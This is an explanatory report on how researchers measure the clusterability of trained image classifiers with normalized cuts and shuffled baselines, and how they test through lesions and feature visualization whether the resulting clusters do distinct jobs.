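# Measuring modularity and clusterability in neural networks as an aid to interpretability

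## How a network is turned into a graph and scored

A neural network computes its outputs using numbers called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Interpretability research tries to work out what those weights compute. The largest networks have trillions of them, far too many to inspect one by one. Programmers make large software easier to understand through modularity. They divide a program into parts that a reader can understand separately, and then use to understand the whole. Without modules, a reader has to know a large fraction of the other components to understand any one of them. If trained networks had modules, researchers could study them part by part too.

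That analogy is the starting point of Filan (2024), *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation from UC Berkeley. Filan names two components of modularity, "structural separation and functional specialization". Structural separation means that the neurons of a module have strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the network. Functional specialization means that each module does some job of its own. A network could easily have the first without the second, since neurons in a tightly connected group can still contribute a little to everything the network does. Filan and coauthors chose the normalized cut, or n-cut, as their score, which measures only structural separation.

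The research began at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a study of small image classifiers. Two 2021 papers superseded it. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues) extended the measurement to larger networks of a different design, and *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues) tested whether the groups of neurons did distinct work. Filan's dissertation combines the two papers. The 2020 paper used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably, which blurs the question of whether clusters do distinct work. In this report, a cluster is any group of neurons that a clustering algorithm returns, and a module is a structurally separate part of the network that also does a distinct job.

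### Neurons, layers and weights

An artificial neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, each holding a single number called its activation. In the simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. This is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Weights connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, but not to neurons in its own layer.

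The MLPs in the 2021 clusterability paper classify 28 by 28 pixel images, mostly of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each MLP has four hidden layers of 256 neurons between the input pixels and the ten outputs, one per class. Counting each pixel as a neuron, the network has 1,818 neurons and just under 400,000 weights.

The other design is the convolutional network (CNN), which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Each kernel produces a channel, a map of how strongly some pattern appears at each position.

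Two training techniques, pruning and dropout, matter to the results. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero during a final phase of training. Filan and colleagues raised the share of zeros from 50% to 90% over that phase. They included pruning because pressure to limit connections plausibly causes modularity in living systems. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, half of them at a time in these MLPs, to reduce overfitting, which is fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. One might expect dropout to work against clusters, because when any input can be switched off, training should favor spreading a neuron's weight over many inputs.

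### From weights to edges

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. To turn an MLP into a graph, Filan and colleagues make each neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. They join neurons in adjacent layers with undirected edges, each weighted by the absolute value of the network weight between the two neurons. In the adjacency matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge. When pruning removes all of a neuron's connections, the neuron no longer does anything, so the researchers drop it from the graph.

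For a CNN, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. The graph excludes the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end of the network. A slice of the kernel links each pair of connected channels, and this slice is a grid of numbers (nine for a 3-by-3 kernel). To get a single edge weight, the researchers add up the absolute values of those numbers (the L1 norm). They also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and got essentially similar results.

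Many CNNs also contain batch normalization, a step between layers that divides each channel's output by its typical spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$. A large raw weight can therefore have a small effect. Hod and colleagues give the full correction, which multiplies the weight by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

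### The normalized cut

The score rests on three sums. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group $X$ is the sum of its neurons' degrees, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. The weight between two separate groups is the total weight of the edges that run from one to the other:

$$d_i=\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{vol}(X)=\sum_{i\in X}d_i,\qquad W(X,Y)=\sum_{i\in X,\,j\in Y}A_{ij}.$$

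Suppose a partition divides all the neurons into $k$ clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$, and write $\overline{X_i}$ for everything outside $X_i$. Then

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Each term is the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster. A low total means a clean division. Some texts halve the sum, so values from different papers can differ by a factor of two. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the total, because the factor cancels.

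Minimizing only the total weight of the cut edges often separates a single node from the rest of the graph, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Dividing by volume penalizes such a split, because all of the lone node's edge weight goes outside its group, which adds a full 1 to the score.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Two parallel paths each run from one input through one hidden neuron to one output. The weights along each path are 0.9, and the weights between the paths are 0.1. Each input and output has degree 1.0 and each hidden neuron has degree 2.0, so each path has volume 4.0. Splitting the network into the two paths cuts four edges with a total weight of 0.4, so the n-cut is 0.4/4.0 + 0.4/4.0 = 0.2.

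If the four weights between the hidden neurons and the outputs are rearranged so that both 0.9s lead to the first output and both 0.1s to the second, the old division into paths severs 1.2 units of weight. The volumes become 4.8 and 3.2, and the n-cut is 1.2/4.8 + 1.2/3.2 = 0.625. This is triple the previous score, although the layer's weights have the same values as before. No other split into two groups gives a lower n-cut.

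The n-cut divided by $k$ is also a probability. Suppose we pick one of the $k$ clusters at random, then pick an edge attached to one of its neurons, with heavier edges proportionally more likely. The n-cut divided by $k$ is the chance that this edge leads out of the cluster, which is 0.1 in the first version of the toy network. If a graph has no structure and we cut it into 12 equal parts, an edge from any part ends in that same part about one time in twelve, so about 11/12 of the weight leaves each part and the n-cut is about 11. Untrained MLPs with randomly initialized weights score between 10.2 and 10.4, and complete separation would score 0.

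### Finding the clusters

The formula scores a given partition. Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large graphs, and the researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. This method starts from the graph Laplacian matrix $L=D-A$, where $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalized version is $L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}L$.

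An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Here each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron. The Laplacian is useful because of an identity that holds for any such assignment $f$:

$$f^{\top}Lf=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2.$$

The right-hand side is small when neurons joined by a heavy edge receive similar numbers. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues assign numbers in this way, so they vary little within a tightly connected group and change mostly across weak edges. If the graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, the eigenvalue 0 occurs $k$ times, and its eigenvectors show exactly which neurons belong to each piece.

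The algorithm computes the first $k$ eigenvectors, those with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each neuron, so each neuron becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space. A standard method called k-means then sorts the points into $k$ groups. It places $k$ centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For the toy network with its parallel paths intact, the first eigenvector is constant, with eigenvalue 0. The second is +1 on every neuron of one path and −1 on every neuron of the other, with eigenvalue 0.2. With $k = 2$, k-means therefore puts each path in its own group.

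Von Luxburg warns that the approximation has no guarantee of quality on real graphs. One example is a ladder-shaped graph with some of its rungs missing. The best division into halves cuts two edges, but a close relative of the algorithm used here cuts a number that grows with the length of the ladder. The n-cut that Filan and colleagues report for a network is therefore the score of the partition the algorithm returned, and a better partition may exist.

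The volume term can also fail. When a few small groups of neurons are almost disconnected from the rest, the algorithm can return those groups as clusters and lump everything else together, which makes the total score close to zero. The researchers saw this in some MLPs trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. They retrained the networks until the problem went away, reasoning that the near-zero scores did not describe most of the network. That seems reasonable, but it makes the measurement depend partly on the experimenter's judgment.

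### Why the comparison needs shuffles

One way to judge whether a network's n-cut is low is to compare it with the n-cuts of randomly initialized networks, which shows whether training has lowered it. Filan and colleagues call the n-cut itself absolute clusterability. But training also changes what kinds of weights a network has. Pruning deletes nine connections in ten, and a graph with so few edges has many more places where a cut removes little weight, however the remaining edges are arranged. Even without pruning, a few large weights among many small ones make a graph easier to divide. Either effect could lower the n-cut without the network being organized at all.

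The researchers build a second comparison from the trained network itself. They randomly shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix, which keeps the layer's weights the same but changes which neurons they connect. For a CNN, they shuffle the edge weights between channels after making the graph. They do this 50 times and run the clustering on each shuffled network. Relative clusterability is how far the trained network's n-cut lies below the n-cuts of the shuffled networks.

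The two strong and two weak weights in the toy network's second layer can be arranged in six ways. Two arrangements make both strong weights share an output, which raises the best n-cut to 0.625, as above. Two make both strong weights leave the same hidden neuron, which gives about 0.25. The remaining two, the original and the original with its outputs swapped, score 0.2. A third of all arrangements therefore match the trained network, so its low score could easily be due to chance. With 65,536 weights between two hidden layers, such a chance match is no longer a serious worry.

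The rank is converted to a one-sided p-value, the probability of a score at least this low if the weights were arranged at random. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* gives the standard p-value for tests that use random replicates as $r/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the number of replicates and $r$ is the rank of the real data in the combined set of $1+R$. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles has rank 1 and a p-value of 1/51, or just under 0.02, which is the lowest possible with 50 shuffles. The 2020 paper used 320 shuffles, so its lowest possible p-value was about 0.003.

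One network with a lower n-cut than all its shuffles is modest evidence, but the same result in five separately trained networks is much stronger, since chance alone would produce that about once in 345 million tries. Because a rank doesn't show how far the network is from its shuffles, Filan and colleagues also compute a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the average of its shuffles.

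In network science, "modularity" is a different quantity. Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* defines it, up to a constant, as the number of edges inside groups minus the number expected if the edges fell at random. This formula includes a random baseline, whereas the n-cut has to be compared with shuffled networks to get one. Newman's baseline keeps each node's expected degree, while shuffling a layer keeps its weights but spreads them evenly over the neurons. A trained network in which some neurons have far heavier connections than others therefore differs from its shuffles in that respect as well. A low p-value rules out a random arrangement of weights, but that is not enough to show that the network has modules.

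### The number of clusters

Spectral clustering returns however many clusters the user requests. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used 4, to avoid an overly simple partition while saving computation. The 2021 clusterability paper used 12, and Hod and colleagues used 16 for most networks and 32 for the largest. Raw n-cuts from different papers are therefore not comparable. Randomly initialized MLPs score about 2.4 with 4 clusters and about 10.3 with 12, which means that on average 60% and 86% of a cluster's edge weight leaves it.

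To test whether the number of clusters mattered, Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned MLPs with 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters, using ten networks in each of four conditions and 320 shuffles per network. The results for 4, 7 and 10 clusters agreed with those for 12. With 2 clusters, none of the 40 networks was significantly clusterable. The researchers conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither too small nor close to the number of neurons.

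The two-cluster scores lie between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks, whereas two halves of a structureless graph would score about 1. The low scores are probably due to depth. An MLP with four hidden layers has five successive sets of connections. If all five carry equal weight and the cut goes through the middle set, separating early layers from late ones, each side loses one fifth of its volume and the n-cut is 0.4. Shuffling within layers does not change the score of that division. With only two clusters to find, the algorithm probably returns something close to this split, so the shuffle test would have no difference to detect.

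### What the graph leaves out

Taking the absolute value of each weight discards its sign, so a weight of 0.9, which makes one neuron excite another, and a weight of −0.9, which makes it suppress the other, become the same edge. The graph also leaves out biases, although a strongly negative bias can keep a neuron at zero on nearly every input. It leaves out the data too, so a large weight from a pixel that is black in every image counts in full, even though it never carries any signal.

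Using only the weights has the advantage that the measurement does not depend on any particular set of inputs. Hod and colleagues also tried a method that uses data, in which they weighted the edge between two neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. This links neurons even in layers far apart. Squaring removes the sign here as well.

The ReLU causes a subtler problem. If someone multiplies all the weights and the bias going into a hidden neuron by 10 and divides the weights coming out of it by 10, the network computes exactly the same function, but its graph changes. Rescaling one hidden neuron of the toy network this way raises its lowest n-cut from 0.20 to about 0.30 and moves one output to the other cluster. When Filan and colleagues train networks directly toward a low n-cut, they hold the size of each neuron's incoming weights fixed, because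 such rescaling would otherwise improve the score without making the network more modular. The ordinary measurement on MLPs uses the weights at whatever scale training left them.

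## Which trained networks turned out to be clusterable

Most of the small MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained had lower n-cuts than shuffled versions of the same networks, usually by a few percent. Convolutional networks gave mixed results, and some were far less clusterable than their shuffled versions.

### Multi-layer perceptrons

The 2020 paper divided pruned MLPs into 4 clusters and compared each network with 320 shuffles. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Filan reports the same on MNIST for all ten networks trained with dropout and for seven of the ten trained without it.

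Even where the networks passed the test, the differences were small. The MNIST networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.000, compared with 2.042 for their shuffles. With four clusters, an average of 50% of a cluster's edge weight left it, compared with 51% in the shuffles. Dropout widened the gap to 46% against 51% on MNIST, and to 43% against 50% on Fashion-MNIST.

The 2021 clusterability paper trained five networks in each condition and used 12 clusters, which makes all its n-cuts higher. Untrained MLPs score about 10.3, meaning that on average 86% of a cluster's edge weight leaves it. After training on MNIST with pruning, the average n-cut is 8.88, or 74%. Adding dropout lowers it to 8.35, or 70%. The clusters are still far from separate, but Filan sees the overall results as grounds for hope that networks are "in some sense modular". *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity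 in Neural Networks* (2025) applies a modified version of the method to single layers of trained networks and describes the resulting clusters as "highly enmeshed".

Shuffling the weights shows how much of the improvement comes from their arrangement. Shuffled versions of the pruned MNIST networks average 9.18, so about four fifths of the fall from 10.3 to 8.88 comes from sparsity and the mix of large and small weights. With dropout, the shuffles average 9.25, and only a little over half of the fall remains after shuffling. Dropout therefore acts mainly on the arrangement of the weights, and it makes the network more clusterable, although one might have expected the opposite.

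*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) suggests a possible reason. In its experiments, each neuron receives random noise during training. When the noise grows with the neuron's activation, nonlinear networks develop separate pathways for separate inputs, on tasks where each output depends on a single input. Dropout is similar, because switching off a strongly active neuron removes more signal than switching off a weakly active one. The tasks in these experiments are far simpler than classifying images, so the link to dropout is only a conjecture.

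Penalties on large weights had less consistent effects. L2 regularization penalizes the sum of squared weights, and L1 regularization the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many weights close to zero. Before pruning, both lowered the n-cut of the image-classifying MLPs but made the networks less clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves. The L1 networks were much less clusterable than their shuffled versions. After pruning, they were no more clusterable than untrained networks.

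### Misleadingly low scores

Tiny, almost disconnected groups of neurons can make an n-cut misleadingly low, because every cluster counts equally in the sum, whatever its size. Suppose a network has a total volume of 1,000, including eleven groups with a volume of 1 each, and 1% of each group's edge weight leads out of it. If the algorithm returns these groups as eleven of its twelve clusters, they add 0.11 to the n-cut. The twelfth cluster contains everything else and adds close to zero, because almost none of its weight leads out. The resulting n-cut of 0.11 looks like near-perfect separation, even though one cluster holds 99% of the network's volume.

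The researchers retrained the L2-regularized MLPs that had near-zero scores of this kind. This removed the lowest scores and so worked against their hypothesis.

Shuffled networks can also contain tiny isolated groups, which complicates the comparison. If a few neurons in a trained layer hold nearly all the large weights, those neurons tie many others together. Shuffling scatters the large weights, so a large weight often joins two neurons that have no other strong connection. Separating such a pair from the rest of the network cuts little weight relative to the pair's total, which gives the shuffled network a low n-cut. This may partly explain why L1 networks do so badly against their shuffles, since L1 regularization leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones.

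### Convolutional networks

Filan and colleagues next trained a small CNN, with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Before training, its n-cut is between 10.90 and 10.95, close to the 11 expected from a graph with no structure. Training made almost every version more clusterable. But pruning, which had helped the MLPs, did not make the small CNNs more clusterable than their shuffles. L1 regularization lowered the n-cut but did not make the networks more clusterable relative to their shuffles. L2 regularization did both, but only before pruning.

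The researchers then trained larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They used a version of VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers. Most of these networks failed the shuffle test, some by a wide margin. The table compares them with the MNIST networks and with two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. All scores are for 12 clusters, and the last two columns give the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster.

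| Network and data | Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Share leaving | Share leaving in shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| MLP, MNIST | pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | no pruning or regularization | 8.19 | 3.82 | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 52.8% | 66.5% |
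| VGG-16, ImageNet | trained by other researchers | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | trained by other researchers | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% |

The plain VGG networks scored 8.19, close to the 8.45 to 8.63 of untrained ones, while shuffled versions of them averaged 3.82. Tiny isolated groups in the shuffled networks may explain part of this gap, because it is hard to see how else a random arrangement could divide so cleanly. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that ordinary training organizes a VGG into clusters.

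Dropout together with pruning reversed the result. The networks' n-cut fell to 6.34 and the shuffles' n-cut rose to 7.98, with the rise contributing more to the reversal than the fall. Combining dropout, L2 regularization and pruning also produced networks with lower n-cuts than their shuffles. Test accuracy was about the same with pruning (88 to 91%) as without it (86 to 90%), so the clusterable networks were not worse classifiers. Dropout is common in practice, as Filan notes, but pruning is not.

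The six ImageNet networks better represent what practitioners built at the time, because other researchers had trained them for accuracy alone. They came from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families of CNN. Clustering was less stable on such large graphs, so Filan and colleagues started k-means from 100 random positions instead of the usual 10. They also made 100 shuffled versions of each network, and each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its shuffled versions.

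That result is statistically strong, but the effect can be very small. In ResNet-50, 34.4% of an average cluster's edge weight leaves it, against 34.9% in the shuffles. A half-point difference can still be significant because an n-cut sums a huge number of weights, so random variation between shuffles mostly cancels out. For VGG-16 the difference is about three and a half points. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable", but "highly" fits the significance of the result better than its size.

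ResNet-50 had one of the best n-cut scores in the 2021 paper, but a bigger network offers more chances to find a good cut. Rohin Shah, editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, made both points there soon after the paper came out and asked what the right baseline was. The shuffles largely answer his question. They score almost as low as the trained network, so nearly all of ResNet-50's apparent advantage comes from its architecture and the sizes of its weights, and very little from how training arranged them.

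### Whether pruning alone explains the result

The strongest results all involve pruning. A reviewer in the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter was concerned that few people prune their networks and that pruning seems almost by definition to make a graph easier to divide. One of the researchers replied that sparse graphs need not be clusterable. Expander graphs, for example, are sparse but hard to divide, although they do not have the layered shape of a neural network. The researcher also pointed out that the shuffled versions of a pruned network are just as sparse as the network itself, yet the trained networks were still more clusterable.

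The reviewer was partly right. Sparsity and the distribution of weights account for most of the fall in n-cut on MNIST, but they don't explain the remaining gap between the trained networks and shuffled versions of them.

Pruning could also help in a less trivial way, by removing connections between clusters. To test this, the researchers also shuffled only the nonzero weights, which changed the strengths of the surviving connections but not their positions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these shuffled networks had lower n-cuts than the ordinary shuffles, so the pattern of surviving connections is itself clusterable. The difference was much larger with dropout. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the strengths of the surviving connections matter too.

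### Networks trained on random labels

Clusterability might also be a by-product of the training algorithm. Filan and colleagues tested this by training networks on images made of random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9. A network can learn nothing from such data except the individual examples.

Networks trained on 60,000 of these images never did better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cut was about 10.3, the same as for untrained networks, and training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 20 made no difference. Pruning reduced the n-cut to about 9.3, but the shuffles also averaged about 9.3, and none of the 20 pruned networks from the shorter runs had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Adjusting and pruning the weights is therefore not enough to make a network more clusterable than chance.

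The researchers then cut the dataset to 3,000 images, few enough to memorize. All ten networks trained without dropout learned every label and beat all their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. They received only about a quarter as many weight updates as the networks that had failed on 60,000 images, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. Dropout does not promote clusters when it stops the network from fitting its training data. With dropout, most networks failed to memorize the images, average training accuracy was 21%, and only six of ten networks beat all their shuffles.

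These experiments link clusterability to success on the training data. They also answer another of Shah's questions, whether a network trained on random labels would be less modular. It is not less modular when it can memorize the labels. The noise networks score 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 of the pruned MNIST networks. This complicates using clusters for interpretability, because random labels have no sub-tasks that a person could recognize, such as detecting a loop or a vertical stroke, yet the networks that memorized them are as clusterable as the ones that learned to read digits.

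### Whether the task matters

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently, so they built several datasets to encourage this. In the "halves" images, two digits or items of clothing appear side by side, each squeezed to half its width. In one version, the two pictures belong to different, randomly chosen classes, and the correct answer is the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. For example, a 7 beside a 5 gives 2. A network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. In the control version, both halves show the same class and the answer is that class, so there is less reason to process them separately.

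The networks that had to add two classes had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled versions than the control networks did. But their n-cuts were no lower than the control networks', so their shuffled versions must have had higher n-cuts. Their weights were of a kind that is harder to divide, and training arranged them better. This partly supports the hypothesis, but the networks that had a reason to work in parallel did not end up more separate than the others.

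For CNNs, the researchers put the two pictures in separate input channels instead, because a CNN applies the same kernels everywhere in an image and its pooling layers discard much of the positional information. On these "stack" images, the networks that had to add two classes were somewhat more clusterable than the controls, both in n-cut and relative to their shuffles. As before, pruning lowered the n-cut but did not make the networks more clusterable relative to their shuffles.

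Polynomial regression gave a clearer result. An MLP receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and must output the values of 512 polynomials. Each polynomial is a sum of some of the nine terms $x^a y^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 0, 1 or 2. Every term except the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so a network could compute the terms in separate places and reuse them. Pruned networks without regularization scored 8.01 and their shuffles 9.30, which means that 67% of a cluster's edge weight leaves it, against 78% in the shuffles. This gap of about 11 points is much bigger than the 2.5 points for MNIST networks trained the same way.

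On the polynomial task, the pruned L1-regularized networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, scoring 6.67 against 8.47, whereas on images L1 had made networks less clusterable than their shuffles. The effect of a regularizer on clusterability evidently depends on the task. The L1 networks fitted the polynomials poorly, though, with a test error eight times that of the unregularized networks. The polynomial results fit the idea that reusable parts encourage clusters, but there was no control task without reusable parts, so something else about the task could be responsible.

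The last experiment contradicted the researchers' expectations. They had thought that clusters might form because different regions of a network handle different types of input. To test this, they mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset in which the network counts white vertical lines on a black background. If each type of image got its own region, networks trained on the mixture should have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either dataset alone.

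Networks trained on mixtures of LINES and MNIST had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either dataset alone. Without dropout, the n-cut of pruned networks was 7.36 on LINES, 8.88 on MNIST and 7.96 on a mixture in which every class contained both kinds of image. In another mixture, classes 0 to 4 contained only lines and classes 5 to 9 only digits. That should have made it easiest to process lines and digits separately, but the n-cut was higher, at 8.26.

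Filan cautions that LINES is artificial and that networks trained on it with dropout generalized badly, with 91% accuracy on the training images and 30% on new ones. The networks trained without dropout classified at least 98% of new images correctly and gave the same ordering. But the comparison relies on raw n-cuts, so differences in the kinds of weights that each dataset produces could also affect the ordering.

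Filan calls the findings on datasets ambiguous and "not predicted by any simple theory". There is good evidence that fitting the training data makes networks more clusterable than chance, and that dropout strengthens this effect when it does not prevent the fitting. Parallel computation may plausibly contribute on some tasks. The idea that each type of input gets its own region of the network failed its only direct test.

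## Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

A low n-cut gives no information about what a cluster computes, and even the networks that memorized random labels had low n-cuts. The weak connections between clusters can also matter a lot, since a single yes-or-no signal from one cluster may determine what another does. To find out whether clusters do distinct work, researchers have to disable them or look at what activates them.

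### The first lesion experiments

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* included a first attempt to test whether clusters do distinct jobs. The researchers trained an MLP on Fashion-MNIST with pruning and dropout, divided it into 10 clusters, and lesioned one subcluster at a time. A subcluster is the set of neurons from one cluster that lie in a single layer, and lesioning it means disabling those neurons and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. They lesioned subclusters because removing a whole cluster would have caused too much damage to interpret, and because early and late layers represent different kinds of things.

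A subcluster counted as important if it contained at least 5% of its layer's neurons and lesioning it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than lesioning any of 100 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Some subclusters were clearly important, but many were too small. Lesioning many others did more damage than lesioning the random groups but reduced accuracy by less than a point.

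The researchers then lesioned pairs of important subclusters in different layers. If an early subcluster mattered on its own but stopped mattering once a later one was gone, they conjectured that the early one sends all its information to the later one. The resulting map linked subclusters of the same cluster, as one would hope. But the inference is shaky, because once one lesion has ruined the network's accuracy, another can't reduce it much further. Even a correct map would show only which groups communicate. The researchers warned that the paper provided "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

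### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues turned lesioning into a systematic test. They start from an ideal modular network in which every sub-task is necessary, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one. Lesioning a group in such a network would hurt performance, because no other group could do its job. They call this importance. Neurons in the same group would also respond to related features of the input, which they call coherence. A program can measure both without a person inspecting the neurons.

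The researchers divide a network into clusters in four ways, building the graph from either weights or correlations between activations, and clustering either the whole network at once or each layer together with its neighbors. They then split the network-wide clusters by layer into subclusters. They compare each subcluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, so that a subcluster does not look important just because it is large.

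This gives each subcluster a rank $r$ from 1 to 20, where 1 means more important or more coherent than all the random groups. The rank becomes a percentile $p=(r-\tfrac12)/20$, and the Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of a network's $n$ subclusters:

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

If the subclusters were no different from random groups, all ranks would be equally likely and the Fisher statistic $F$ would average 0.98. A subcluster that ranks first contributes 3.69 to the average and one that ranks last contributes 0.03, so high ranks count for much more than low ones. If 40% of the subclusters ranked first and 60% ranked last, $F$ would be about 1.49, well above chance, even though most subclusters did worse than every random group. A high $F$ therefore means that unusually many subclusters rank near the top, but the rest can rank poorly.

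Hod and colleagues also compute an effect measure to describe the typical subcluster. It is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all subclusters, where $x$ is a subcluster's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random groups. It ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference from random groups. Near 1, each 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 10% in the underlying score.

The researchers apply this procedure to four measurements. Two come from lesions:

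- The accuracy drop is the loss in overall test accuracy, and it measures importance.
- The class-wise range is the largest accuracy drop for any class minus the smallest. A large range suggests that the subcluster serves some classes more than others, which is one form of coherence.

The other two use feature visualization, which starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to activate chosen neurons as strongly as possible:

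- The visualization score is the total activation that the best image achieves across the subcluster. If one image can strongly activate all the neurons together, they probably detect related features.
- The output entropy measures how undecided the network is about the class of that image. Low entropy suggests that the subcluster is associated with a particular class.

The visualization score adds up absolute values before the ReLU, so a neuron that the image pushes far below zero counts as strongly activated even though its output would be zero. Like the graph, the score does not distinguish neurons that respond alike from neurons that respond in opposite ways.

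### What the tests found

The table gives the results for network-wide clusters based on weights. Results for the small networks and the CIFAR-10 networks are averages over five training runs. Hod and colleagues did not run every test on every ImageNet network.

| Network and data | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class-wise range: Fisher | Visualization score: Fisher | Output entropy: Fisher |
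|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | – | 1.91 | 1.03 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | – | – |

Important subclusters were unusually common. The Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method. But the average effect was above 1 in only seven of them, so in most cases the typical subcluster was no more important than a random group.

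VGG-16 on ImageNet is the clearest success. Its Fisher statistic of 2.54 shows that many subclusters ranked at or near the top, and its effect measure of 1.205 means that lesioning a typical subcluster reduced accuracy about 50% more than lesioning a random group. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 also have a Fisher statistic well above chance, at 1.50, but their effect measure is only 0.682, which means that lesioning a typical subcluster did roughly half as much damage as lesioning a random group. Clustering found some important groups in these networks and many that hardly mattered. The unimportant groups may arise because regularization leaves many channels almost unused and clustering puts those channels together.

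Subclusters were also easier to activate jointly than random groups. All 20 Fisher statistics for the visualization score were above chance, although the average differences were mostly small. The largest effects, 1.33 and 1.38, came from clustering the CIFAR-10 networks by activation correlations. That method groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together, so it is not surprising that one image can activate them together. The weight-based results are more informative because clustering by weights uses no images. On the two ImageNet VGGs, they were about as strong as the activation-based results.

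There was almost no sign that subclusters specialize by class. The CIFAR-10 networks were an exception, with a class-wise Fisher statistic of 2.12, but their effect measure of 0.407 means that this result reflects a minority of subclusters. The average class-wise range was smaller for subclusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations. A small range is expected where a lesion does little damage overall. But in VGG-16, lesioning subclusters did more damage than lesioning random groups, and the damage was still spread more evenly over the classes. These subclusters seem to be useful for many classes, as a detector for edges or textures would be.

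Redundancy could explain some of these results. If several neurons are near copies of each other, clustering will probably group them, and the group will be coherent and perhaps important without performing any larger sub-task. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. Clustering by activations should pick up copies more readily than clustering by weights, yet it did not give reliably better results. They also trained VGGs on CIFAR-10 without dropout or L2 regularization, which should leave fewer redundant neurons. For network-wide weight clusters, the effect measure for importance rose from 0.682 to 1.033, but the Fisher statistic fell from 1.50 to 1.27. This means the typical subcluster became more important, although exceptionally important ones became rarer. Redundancy is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but it may still contribute.

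The most recognizable jobs appeared in a small demonstration outside the main experiments. Hod and colleagues clustered MLPs trained to add two digits shown side by side in the "halves" images. Almost all the first-layer subclusters responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups were much less selective. People can understand this division of labor, but the researchers had designed the task to encourage it.

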